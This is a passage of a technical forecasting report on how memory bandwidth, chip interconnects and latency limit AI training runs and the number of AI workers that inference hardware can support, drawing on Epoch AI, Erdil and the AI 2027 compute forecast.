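The trend is most likely to hold for workloads far above the balance point. A training run with 16,000 tokens per chip performs very roughly 50 times as many operations per byte as an H100 needs. If the balance point doubles every 5.2 years, as in the 2023 data, memory bandwidth would not limit such a run for about 30 years. The links between chips leave much less room, and spreading a run over more chips without enlarging the batch leaves fewer tokens on each. The trend could therefore fail much sooner for very large runs.

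Decoding for a few users is already below the balance point, so its speedup depends on how fast memory bandwidth improves. On the 2023 trends, a chip's FLOP/s would grow 20-fold in a decade and its memory bandwidth 5.4-fold, so a forecast based on FLOP/s would overstate the speedup almost fourfold. On the H100-to-B200 trend, the error would be close to zero. If developers use more of their compute to run AI and less to train it, the accuracy of the whole forecast depends more on which trend continues.

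Some of the past adaptations also can't continue indefinitely. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cuts memory traffic fourfold. Moving from 4 bits to one, the smallest possible size, would cut it fourfold again, but a model might lose too much accuracy long before then.

Takeoff itself could also break the relation. Davidson's equation for turning research into FLOP per dollar comes from decades in which arithmetic and memory improved at particular relative rates, and a surge of research might not speed up both equally. Memory could even improve faster than arithmetic if it became more valuable to work on. In either case, new memory factories would take time to build.

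### Tracking more than FLOP

Epoch AI's GATE model measures hardware in FLOP per dollar, but Epoch now uses a broader measure for chips that run AI. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. The figure of 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity is based on this index.

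Replacing peak FLOP/s with peak memory bandwidth would not be enough, because chips do not reach their peak bandwidth either. Epoch AI fitted a model of decoding speed to 111 benchmark runs on Nvidia chips. In the best fit, the chips used 65% of their peak FLOP/s when arithmetic was the limit, but only 30% of their peak bandwidth when data movement was the limit. The 30% figure partly reflects time the chips spent sending data to each other.

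A more ambitious proposal from 2026 is to replace the single index with a separate model of each type of chip. Forecasters would track what currently limits each type's design, manufacture and use in data centres, and estimate how much performance would improve if engineers removed that limit. The argument is that chip designs are becoming too different to compare. Groq's processors, for example, keep a model's weights in memory on the chip and have no HBM. They would add nothing to a count of HBM bandwidth, yet each can read 150 terabytes per second, almost 19 times as much as a B200. Epoch AI's total for shipped bandwidth leaves out Groq.

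The proposal would also cover improvements that don't appear in chip specifications. Processing a prompt mostly needs arithmetic, while generating the answer mostly needs bandwidth. Nvidia has designed a system that gives these two jobs to different chips, so each chip spends less time idle. The system serves more users with the same peak FLOP/s and bandwidth.

A takeoff model with this much detail would need a growth rate and market share for every chip type, and forecasters would have to guess these for designs that barely exist yet. Separate figures for arithmetic and bandwidth, each with its own utilisation, would be easier to maintain and would capture most of the differences between the Nvidia chips compared here. GPUs will probably stay dominant until about 2028, so ignoring rival designs should introduce little error into a forecast that ends then. It could matter more for Cotra's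 hardware forecast, which runs to 2100.

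## How data movement limits the size of a training run

Each H100 has plenty of memory bandwidth for its share of a training run today, but that share shrinks as developers spread a run over more chips. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a run can get before data movement limits it, and GATE's developers cite their estimate as a limitation. For a three-month run on 2024 hardware, utilisation begins to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Faster links between servers could raise that point to about 10³⁰, but beyond about 10³¹ no number of chips could finish the run within three months.

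Testing the limits by experiment would take millions of chips, so the estimates come from a theoretical model. It represents a language model as a stack of blocks, each of which multiplies the data by two weight matrices in sequence. It leaves out some smaller operations and assumes that chips never fail, so real runs will probably reach the limits earlier.

### Four ways to divide the work

A training step runs a batch of tokens forward through all the blocks, then works backwards through them to compute the gradient, which is the correction to each weight. Chips can share this work in four ways.

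**Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups then sum their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. Each copy receives about two numbers per weight in every step.

**Pipeline parallelism** puts successive blocks of the model on different chips, and each chip passes its results to the next. This produces little traffic, but later chips have to wait for earlier ones. If the whole batch goes through an eight-stage pipeline at once, each chip is idle seven-eighths of the time. Engineers therefore split the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. With 32 microbatches, the idle share falls to 18%. A newer schedule removes the idle time by postponing part of the gradient calculation, but it needs about twice as many microbatches as there are stages.

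**Tensor parallelism** splits individual weight matrices across chips. Each chip has only part of each result, so the chips have to combine their partial results in every block, during both the forward and backward passes.

**Expert parallelism** works only for sparse (mixture-of-experts) models. Each block of such a model contains several alternative sets of weights, called experts, and sends each token to one or a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts.

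The table below shows the traffic for each method, calculated from the paper's formulas, when eight chips share a model with 100 blocks and 121 billion parameters at a batch size of 4 million tokens. The expert row assumes a sparse version of the model with eight experts in each block.

| Method | What the chips exchange | Numbers exchanged per step |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Results at the boundaries between stages | 0.7 trillion |
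| Data | Gradients, once per step | 1.7 trillion |
| Expert | Token data, between blocks | 8.5 trillion |
| Tensor | Partial results, in every block | 138 trillion |

Tensor parallelism moves 200 times as much data as pipeline parallelism here, so developers usually keep it within a group of chips that NVLink connects.

Large runs combine several methods of dividing the work among chips. The traffic for each method grows with the number of ways it divides the work, while the number of chips is the product of all those numbers. Dividing the work a little by each method therefore moves less data than dividing it a lot by one. The developers of Falcon-180B, a 2023 language model, used 64 copies of the model, each split across eight pipeline stages with eight-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 4,096 chips. With 4,096 complete copies, the gradient traffic would have been 65 times as large,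 and no single chip could have held a copy.

### Why larger runs leave less work per chip

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that developers follow the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 finding that a given amount of compute produces the best model when the training data has about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters needs 120N² FLOP. A model ten times larger needs 100 times the compute, so developers need 100 times as many chips to train it in the same three months.

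But a single training step contains only ten times as much arithmetic if the batch size stays the same, so each chip gets a tenth as much work per step. A larger batch gives each chip more work, but in the baseline scenario batch size grows only with the sixth root of training compute, or 2.2-fold in this example. Each chip's work per step still falls by almost 80%.

Small matrix multiplications have low arithmetic intensity, meaning they do little arithmetic per byte of data moved. A matrix multiplication can be pictured as a box whose sides are the rows and columns of the weight matrix and the number of tokens. The arithmetic is proportional to the box's volume and the data movement to its surface area, so halving all three sides cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 needs all three sides to be about 900 to keep its arithmetic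 units busy.

Splitting a training run across more chips increases the total traffic between them. Suppose developers use 16 times as many chips for the same model and batch. They add the least traffic if they double the number of model copies, double the pipeline stages and split each tensor across four times as many chips. The total arithmetic in each step is unchanged, but the total traffic doubles. With 16 times the chips and links, the arithmetic takes a sixteenth of the time and the communication an eighth. Chips can communicate while they calculate, so utilisation falls only once communication takes longer than arithmetic.

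We can work out where this happens for servers with eight H100s each, using 100 blocks and a batch of 4 million tokens. For the network to keep up, each server needs a piece of the weight matrix measuring at least 26,400 by 26,400. For memory to keep up, it needs to process at least 591 tokens at a time. The largest cluster that satisfies both conditions has:

- 100 pipeline stages, one for each block
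- 34 copies of the model, because each copy has to cut its share of the batch into about 200 microbatches of 591 tokens
- a 90-way tensor split of each matrix.

Multiplying these gives about 306,000 servers, or 2.4 million chips. In three months at full speed, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and train a model with 12.6 trillion parameters. A larger run in the same time would need more servers, and each server's share of the work would be below the minimum.

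Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that this figure could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. The limit depends on the fourth power of the minimum matrix size, so if that size were 13,200 instead of 26,400, the largest efficient run would be 16 times larger.

### The simulated limits

The full model simulates each level of a chip's memory and the different link speeds within and between servers. It searches the possible ways to divide a run and chooses the fastest. The table shows the size at which a three-month run falls below 80% of the utilisation a single chip can sustain. Dense models use all their weights for every token.

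| Hardware | Dense models, FLOP | Sparse models, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, NVLink between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, NVLink between all chips and a tenth of the latency | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| H100, unlimited network bandwidth and a tenth of the latency | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

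The largest efficient training run is smaller on H100s than on A100s because the H100 has higher balance points, so each chip needs a larger piece of work to stay busy. A forecaster who tracked only FLOP per dollar would count the H100 as a clear improvement and miss that it reduces the maximum size of an efficient run.

Improving both bandwidth and latency gains much more than improving either alone. With NVLink between all the chips, the network is fast enough for each matrix to be divided into very small pieces that can stay in fast on-chip memory. Latency then becomes the bottleneck. The simulation gives a latency limit of 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP on a training run, while a simpler calculation from latency alone gives 3 × 10³⁰, hence the round figure of 10³⁰.

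Developers can still train larger models beyond these limits, but at a higher price per useful FLOP. While bandwidth is the bottleneck, a cluster with 16 times as many chips does about eight times as much work. Cost could therefore limit a run before physical constraints do. The paper estimates that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at the September 2024 price of $3.50 an hour for an H100. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would cost at least $20 billion at the same price, so utilisation begins to fall at a scale that the largest companies could afford.

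Meta measured a small version of the same effect when training Llama 3.1 405B. Utilisation was 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384, with the same total batch. Meta attributed the drop to each copy of the model receiving a smaller share of the batch. If every further doubling reduced utilisation by the same proportion, about 5%, it would be about 29% at 2.4 million chips. That extrapolation is crude and probably pessimistic, since larger runs can use larger batches. But the simulation shows almost no loss at Llama's scale, which suggests that real clusters start to lose efficiency at smaller sizes than it predicts.

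### The latency wall

Adding chips can always increase a cluster's total bandwidth, even if the chips use it inefficiently, but it cannot shorten the minimum delay in each operation. These delays add up because training is a long chain of operations that have to happen in order. A block cannot start until the previous block has finished, and a training step cannot start until the previous step has updated the weights.

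Each block performs two matrix multiplications in sequence on the way forward and two on the way back. With L blocks and a minimum time t for each multiplication and the communication that follows it, a step takes at least 4Lt. A run on 20N tokens with a batch of B tokens has 20N ÷ B steps. All of them have to fit into the length of the run:

(20N ÷ B) × 4Lt ≤ length of the run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and its network communication. They measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, however small the matrices, and added about the same amount for the network. With 100 blocks, a training step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run can fit about 2.2 billion such steps, which process 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens if each step uses 4 million. That is enough data for a model with 440 trillion parameters,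 which would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a 2024 companion article, calls this limit the latency wall. With 120 blocks instead of 100, it gets 400 trillion parameters and, after rounding, the same limit of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Current runs are far below this limit. On the same assumptions, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest known run in 2024, has about 3 million steps, so each can last 2.4 seconds, almost 700 times the minimum. This ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of compute, so in a run 10,000 times larger, each step could last about seven times the minimum.

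The limit on training compute also rises with the square of the number of steps that fit in the run. Halving the latency allows twice as many steps, enough to train a model with twice the parameters on twice the data, which takes four times the compute. Extending the run from three months to six has the same effect. However, developers rarely train for longer than six months, because better chips and algorithms would make the model obsolete before they released it.

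Latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance, according to Epoch AI. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold reduction is perhaps the most engineers could achieve without a very different technology. That would bring t to 900 nanoseconds, only a few times longer than a single read from a chip's main memory, and raise the wall about 100-fold.

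Another 2024 study from Epoch AI, on whether AI training could keep growing until 2030, gives a range for the latency wall of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. It allows runs of two to nine months and compares latency with three other constraints:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power for a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power for a network of US data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
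| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030 and that power was likely to be the first constraint. By this estimate, latency would not matter this decade. But 2 × 10²⁹ is ten times the size at which eight-chip H100 servers start to lose efficiency, and the study's four main constraints do not include bandwidth inside a data centre. A developer training at that size would need better links than those servers have, a larger batch, or enough money to accept low utilisation.

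### Larger batches

Batch size is the assumption that matters most. The point where utilisation falls and the latency wall are both proportional to (B ÷ L)², where B is batch size and L is depth, so doubling the batch at the same depth makes the largest run four times bigger. A larger batch also gives each chip more tokens to work on.

Developers cannot enlarge the batch indefinitely, because extra tokens eventually stop improving the gradient. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the correction that all possible training data would suggest, and averaging over more tokens makes the estimate less noisy. Once it is accurate enough, further tokens add little. Researchers at OpenAI described this in 2018 with a simple formula:

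improvement per step = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + B₀ ÷ B)

B₀ is the critical batch size. Doubling a batch that is a tenth of the critical size makes each step 83% more effective, close to the ideal of 100%. Doubling a batch that is already at the critical size makes each step only 33% more effective, so two-thirds of the extra computation is wasted.

The critical batch size grows as a model improves, since a better model makes subtler errors and needs more data to detect them. How quickly it grows is uncertain, and the forecast depends heavily on the answer:

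| Assumed growth of the batch | Where H100 utilisation falls, dense models |
|---|---|
| Sixth root of training compute (baseline) | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Tokens to the power of 0.47 (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| About the cube root of training compute (DeepSeek, 2024) | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

For a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the baseline gives a batch of about 27 million tokens, while Zhang's formula gives about 110 million. This fourfold difference in batch size accounts for much of the roughly hundredfold difference in the largest run, because a bigger run allows a bigger batch, which in turn allows a still bigger run.

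Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the DeepSeek result rather optimistic. DeepSeek trained many of its models on more than the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, so the result may not apply to runs that follow the Chinchilla law. If it did apply, the latency wall could rise to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world does in a year.

Training on more tokens per parameter lowers the latency wall. Companies often train a smaller model on more tokens than the Chinchilla law recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. At the same depth and batch size, the wall is inversely proportional to the number of tokens per parameter. Using 60 tokens per parameter instead of 20 lowers the wall from about 2 × 10³¹ to 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Using fewer tokens per parameter than the law recommends raises the wall, but produces a less capable model for the same compute.

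Different training algorithms might also help. Second-order methods could make much larger batches useful by using the curvature of the error as well as its slope. But estimating that curvature takes a lot of computation, and it is unclear whether these methods will ever be practical for the largest models.

### Wider and shallower models

Developers could also use fewer, wider blocks. Chips can split the work within a block, but each block has to wait for the one before it. Halving the number of blocks at the same batch size would quadruple the size of the largest possible run.

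The baseline instead assumes that larger models are deeper. In the Chinchilla study, the number of layers grew with roughly the 0.27 power of the number of parameters. By this rule, a model with 1 trillion parameters would have about 150 layers, and one with 15 trillion would have about 320. In the baseline, the critical batch size grows at a similar rate, with the cube root of the number of parameters. The two effects nearly cancel, so the simple calculations can keep both the number of layers and the critical batch size constant.

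The evidence for this rule is weak. The rule fits the Chinchilla models closely, but their developers chose those models' shapes without testing whether others would have worked as well. If a 15-trillion-parameter model performed as well with 100 layers as with 320, the ceiling would be about ten times higher.

The ceiling is harder to judge for sparse models. With more experts, each expert processes fewer tokens, so each piece of work is smaller. Sparsity raises the ceiling only if the largest useful batch size grows faster than the square root of the number of experts. The baseline assumes, without much evidence, that it grows exactly as the square root, so the simulation's advantage for sparse models on A100s and H100s could disappear if the true relation is weaker.

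### Communicating less often

Developers can also make communication less frequent. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, lets each copy of a model take hundreds of training steps alone before the copies combine their changes. In its first experiments, eight copies matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. A follow-up study in 2025 trained models with up to 10 billion parameters and found that DiLoCo worked well with larger batches than ordinary training.

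DiLoCo greatly reduces the traffic from data parallelism, which makes it attractive for training across distant sites. It does not affect the traffic within each copy of the model, where the tensor and pipeline splits produce most of the communication in a very large run, and it does not shorten the chain of blocks in a training step. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, the latency wall would rise only if the copies could work separately on more tokens without learning less from each one, which would mean a higher critical batch size. The 2025 result is encouraging, but the model in the H100 example above has over 1,000 times as many parameters as the one in that result.

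Ordinary training across several sites may be possible even without such methods. Epoch AI expects connections between data centres to reach 4 to 20 petabits per second if current trends continue, enough for runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

A rough calculation supports the lower figure. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters. Sending one 16-bit number for each parameter over a connection of 4 petabits per second takes 0.16 seconds, and combining the gradients from many sites takes about twice that. With the baseline batch of 39 million tokens, each step of a three-month run would last 0.38 seconds. The exchange just fits within a step, provided that the chips can do other work while it runs.

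Distance also adds latency, but only once per step if each site holds complete copies of the model. A delay of a few hundredths of a second would be tolerable in a 0.38-second step. Training would slow severely if chips at different sites had to combine partial results in every block, because the delay would recur each time.

### Whether the limits are three years away

In late 2024, Epoch AI expected training runs to reach the limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years, but its own figures imply about four. The largest known run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so reaching the limit would take a 400-fold increase, and training compute had historically grown four- to fivefold a year. Three years is about right for a 100-fold increase, which is the figure in the paper's abstract, where the limit is rounded to 10²⁸.

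Two years later, growth appears to have been slower than the trend. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That figure includes the training that follows pretraining, as backslashN points out on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, says that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses to train Claude, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

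"Most" allows for larger runs, and companies rarely publish the size of their biggest ones. One of the largest public estimates is Epoch AI's, of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. In a reply to backslashN, forum member Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the pretraining run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth of 4.2-fold a year from the 2024 baseline would have produced a run of about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by late 2026.

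A training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be 40 times the size of Grok 4's. If growth resumed from Grok 4's size at the end of 2026, at 4.2-fold a year, developers would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2029. Starting instead from Nesov's guess for January 2027, they would reach it in late 2028. Both dates are at least a year later than Epoch AI's forecast.

Newer hardware has probably raised the limit as well. The 2024 calculation was based on servers with eight chips, but Nvidia's Blackwell racks connect 72 over NVLink. If the network between racks still carries 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, and each rack is treated as one large server, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the B200, around 15 times the figure for H100 servers. A three-month training run of that size would take about 19 million chips, so power or chip production could easily stop developers first.

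The racks do much less to raise the latency wall, but if training runs grew 4.2-fold a year from Grok 4's size, developers would not reach that wall, at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, until about 2034.

Developers can now also use more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Kaplan uses these results to show how much reinforcement learning can add after pretraining.

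Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model does not describe reinforcement learning well. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at tasks, which groups of chips can do separately, without exchanging gradients for every token. Developers could therefore spread the work over more chips and sites than a pretraining run allows. But the AI model still has to generate each attempt one token at a time, so memory bandwidth and latency limit how quickly it can finish.

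## Counting AI workers by memory bandwidth

GATE and Davidson's model both count AI workers by dividing the available compute by the compute each worker requires. If the workers are language models, a chip's arithmetic units often have to wait for data from memory during decoding, and the division then overestimates the number of workers. The size of the error depends on how many requests the chip serves at once and how much text each one involves.

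### One model on one chip

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, on a single H100. At every step, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes of weights, and it performs two operations per parameter for each token:

reading the weights: 70 billion bytes ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 21 milliseconds

arithmetic for one token: 140 billion operations ÷ 1,979 trillion per second ≈ 0.07 milliseconds

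The second line uses the H100's peak rate for 8-bit numbers, which is twice its 16-bit rate. A single user gets about 48 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units work 0.3% of the time.

If several requests share a step, the chip reads the weights once for all of them. A step takes 21 milliseconds with up to 295 requests, the point at which the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. With 295 requests, the chip generates about 14,000 tokens per second, and each user still receives tokens as fast as a single user would. Beyond that, total output stops rising and each user's tokens arrive more slowly.

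This best case leaves out the text that the model has already read and written. The chip stores data for every earlier token in a key-value cache, and it reads the whole cache each time it generates a new token. *How fast can an LLM go?*, a blog post that works out the limits for a model of this size, gives the cache size as 164 kilobytes per token. Each request has its own cache, so serving requests together doesn't reduce the amount of cache data the chip reads for each one.

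At a context of about 1,500 tokens, reading one request's cache takes as long as doing its arithmetic. With longer contexts, each extra request adds more memory time than arithmetic time, so arithmetic never becomes the limit, however many requests share the step. At 100,000 tokens, which an AI agent working on a large codebase can reach, the cache takes up 16 gigabytes. Reading it takes 4.9 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.2 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units would be busy only 4% of the time even with unlimited requests.

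The caches also have to fit in memory. The weights leave 10 gigabytes free on an 80-gigabyte H100, enough for 295 requests only if each context stays below about 200 tokens. Providers therefore spread the model over several chips. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations with agents strain even the chips' combined memory, so providers move some caches to ordinary computer memory or solid-state drives.

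These figures assume that the chip reaches its peak speeds and that nothing else takes time. *How fast can an LLM go?* compares its calculations with benchmarks in which most systems reach 20–50% of the theoretical performance. The example also leaves out prompt processing, which makes much better use of the arithmetic units because the chip handles all the tokens of a prompt together. On two H100s, processing a 1,024-token prompt takes 37 milliseconds, about as long as generating three tokens for each of 64 users.

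### The price of speed

A provider can make each token arrive sooner by splitting the weights over more chips, which then read their shares at the same time. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates how far this can go. In a simplified form of his model:

time per token = layers × 4 × network delay + the larger of (bytes read ÷ total bandwidth) and (operations ÷ total FLOP/s)

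Each layer has four matrix multiplications in sequence, and after each one the chips have to combine their partial results. Adding chips shrinks the second part of the sum but lengthens the network delay, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips.

If each hop between chips takes one microsecond, the fastest arrangement for running Llama 3 70B in 16-bit format uses 26 H100s. Each token takes 4.3 milliseconds, including 2.6 of network delay and 1.6 of memory reads. That gives 234 tokens per second, and adding more chips would slow the model down.

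Erdil concludes that latency limits decoding speed more than memory bandwidth does when contexts are short. Doubling memory bandwidth alone reduces the time per token by at most about 20%. The chips Groq used in 2024 could read 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as much as an H100, but Groq served models only two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia chips. Peak arithmetic speed matters even less. An H100 has about eight times the 16-bit FLOP/s of a V100, but in Erdil's full model, switching from V100s to H100s raises the top speed for Llama 3 70B only from 105 to 152 tokens per second.

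The full model adds limited network bandwidth, software delays and long contexts, and finds the highest speed available at each price. Network bandwidth gives providers a reason to serve fewer requests together. The chips read the weights once per step regardless of the number of requests, but they have to exchange intermediate results for every request. The table shows the results for H100s at $2 an hour, with 8-bit weights and a small model drafting tokens ahead:

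| Model | Top speed, tokens per second | Best-value speed | Cost per million tokens | Chips | Requests together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |

"Best value" assumes that customers will pay much more for faster tokens, which Erdil infers from the prices and speeds that providers offered in 2024. He estimates that at practical speeds, decoding uses the hardware three to five times less efficiently than prompt processing does.

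Erdil did not fit the model to data, but its predictions are close to several measurements. It predicts that a dense model's top speed falls with the square root of its size. Google's best times for the 8, 62 and 540 billion parameter versions of PaLM were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, which closely match that prediction. The saving from larger batches also appears in practice. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost 2.6-fold.

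The trade-off is just as steep on Nvidia's newest hardware. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results that the benchmarking group MLCommons published in November for the Vera Rubin NVL72 platform. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system generated 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, each user received 161 tokens per second, so each AI worker would be five times as fast, but total output fell 61-fold to 804.

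### The smaller of two limits

A takeoff model could allow for this by counting workers twice and keeping the lower figure:

workers = the smaller of (FLOP/s supply ÷ FLOP/s per worker) and (bandwidth supply ÷ bytes per second per worker)

The bytes depend on how the provider serves the model:

bytes per second per worker = tokens per second × (weights ÷ requests sharing a step + cache)

The next table applies both limits to the 70-billion-parameter model, with each worker generating 50 tokens per second. It gives workers per H100 at peak speeds, ignoring network delays:

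| Context, tokens | Requests sharing a step | FLOP limit | Bandwidth limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 1 | 283 | 1 |
| Very short | 64 | 283 | 61 |
| Very short | 295 | 283 | 283 |
| 10,000 | 64 | 238 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 64 | 98 | 4 |

An estimate of the number of AI workers based on a FLOP count is accurate when contexts are very short and batches are large, but at a context length of 100,000 tokens it is about 26 times too high. At the utilisation rates that Epoch AI fitted to decoding benchmarks, the error would be about twice as large.

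The world's AI chips had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If all of that capacity came from H100s running this model with 100,000-token contexts, there would be enough arithmetic capacity for about 1.5 billion AI workers but only enough memory bandwidth for 57 million.

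The bandwidth limit depends on batch size and context length, and batch size is probably the smaller problem for a forecast of the whole economy. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, so providers of popular models should have plenty of requests to batch together. Context length is harder to rule out as a problem. According to the Nvidia article *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, and the tokens from each step become input to the next.

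The number of AI workers also depends on which model they run on. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. Small models need fewer bytes and fewer FLOP per token.

Slow workers run into a third limit, memory capacity. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so bandwidth runs out before capacity only if each worker generates more than about 42 tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second, an H100 has enough bandwidth for 19 workers with 100,000-token contexts, but enough memory for fewer than five. A provider could support more workers by storing the caches of idle ones elsewhere.

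### Many slow workers or a few fast ones

AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027, comes with a forecast that counts AI workers by memory bandwidth (Dean, 2025, *Compute Forecast*). Dean measures the world's chip supply and the size of training runs by arithmetic, but he counts the AI researchers in units of one H100's memory bandwidth, because generating each token requires reading the weights and the cache from memory.

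Dean expects the leading company to design its own inference chip by 2027. Each would have the arithmetic of 100 H100s but the bandwidth of 200, with 17.8 terabytes of memory, and cost about $600,000. The company devotes 6% of its compute to running AI researchers:

| | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference chips | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Model size, parameters | 10 trillion | 2 trillion |
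| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second per copy | 230 | 430 |

The forecast's summary gives a more optimistic estimate for the end of the year, with about a million copies each generating 500 words per second, 50 times the speed of human thought.

Dean estimates the number of copies and their speed by interpolating between two extremes. With 1,000 of the chips and a 10-trillion-parameter model in 4-bit format, the company could put one instance of the model on each chip and fill the remaining memory with caches. That gives 440,000 copies, each generating 45 tokens per second. Alternatively, it could spread each instance over ten chips and have each instance serve only ten requests at a time. That gives 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each, but about a fifteenth as many tokens in total.

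The 1,000 fast copies might still do more research than the 440,000 slow ones. The penalty for having many researchers work in parallel is one of the most influential inputs in Davidson's model, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research group Forethought, includes the same effect. Suppose that doubling every researcher's speed doubles progress, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by only 41% (a factor of the square root of two). Then the fast copies make 43% more progress than the slow ones, so counting workers or tokens would rank the two arrangements in the wrong order.

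But Dean assumes that communication between the ten chips takes no time. For his 250-layer model, Erdil's simplified formula gives about 4.3 milliseconds of network delay per token on ten chips, compared with 0.7 milliseconds for reading memory. With that delay, the fast copies would generate about 200 tokens per second instead of 1,350 and do only a fifth as much research as the slow ones. Dean is fairly confident that communication would not change his results much, and custom chips could have shorter delays than today's hardware. But for him to be right at this extreme, the delay would have to fall far below Erdil's estimate.

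The slow extreme assumes that each chip can do enough arithmetic to generate 45 tokens per second for each of 440 requests, which takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. That is nearly the peak throughput of a chip with the arithmetic of 100 H100s, even if 4-bit operations run four times as fast as 16-bit ones. At a realistic utilisation, arithmetic would be the limit, so counting by bandwidth alone can overstate the number of workers as well.

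More recent forecasts have gone back to a single measure of compute. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier AI 2027 forecasts with one model of both timelines and takeoff. It adds AI labour to human labour on each coding task, and calculates AI labour as compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. By default, it also takes the square root of total coding labour to allow for the difficulty of working in parallel. The calculation has no separate term for memory bandwidth.

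Forethought likewise starts from effective compute. Its example uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who reviewed GATE, that a million-fold increase in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. This would turn 30,000 AI researchers at 30 times human speed into 30 million at 120 times human speed, generating 4,000 times as many tokens in total. Because the scenario relies on better software, the chips would have roughly the same bandwidth as before, so better algorithms would have to cut the bytes read per token about 4,000-fold. They might do this by making models smaller, but an algorithm that saves FLOP doesn't necessarily save bytes in proportion.

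### Decoding inside training

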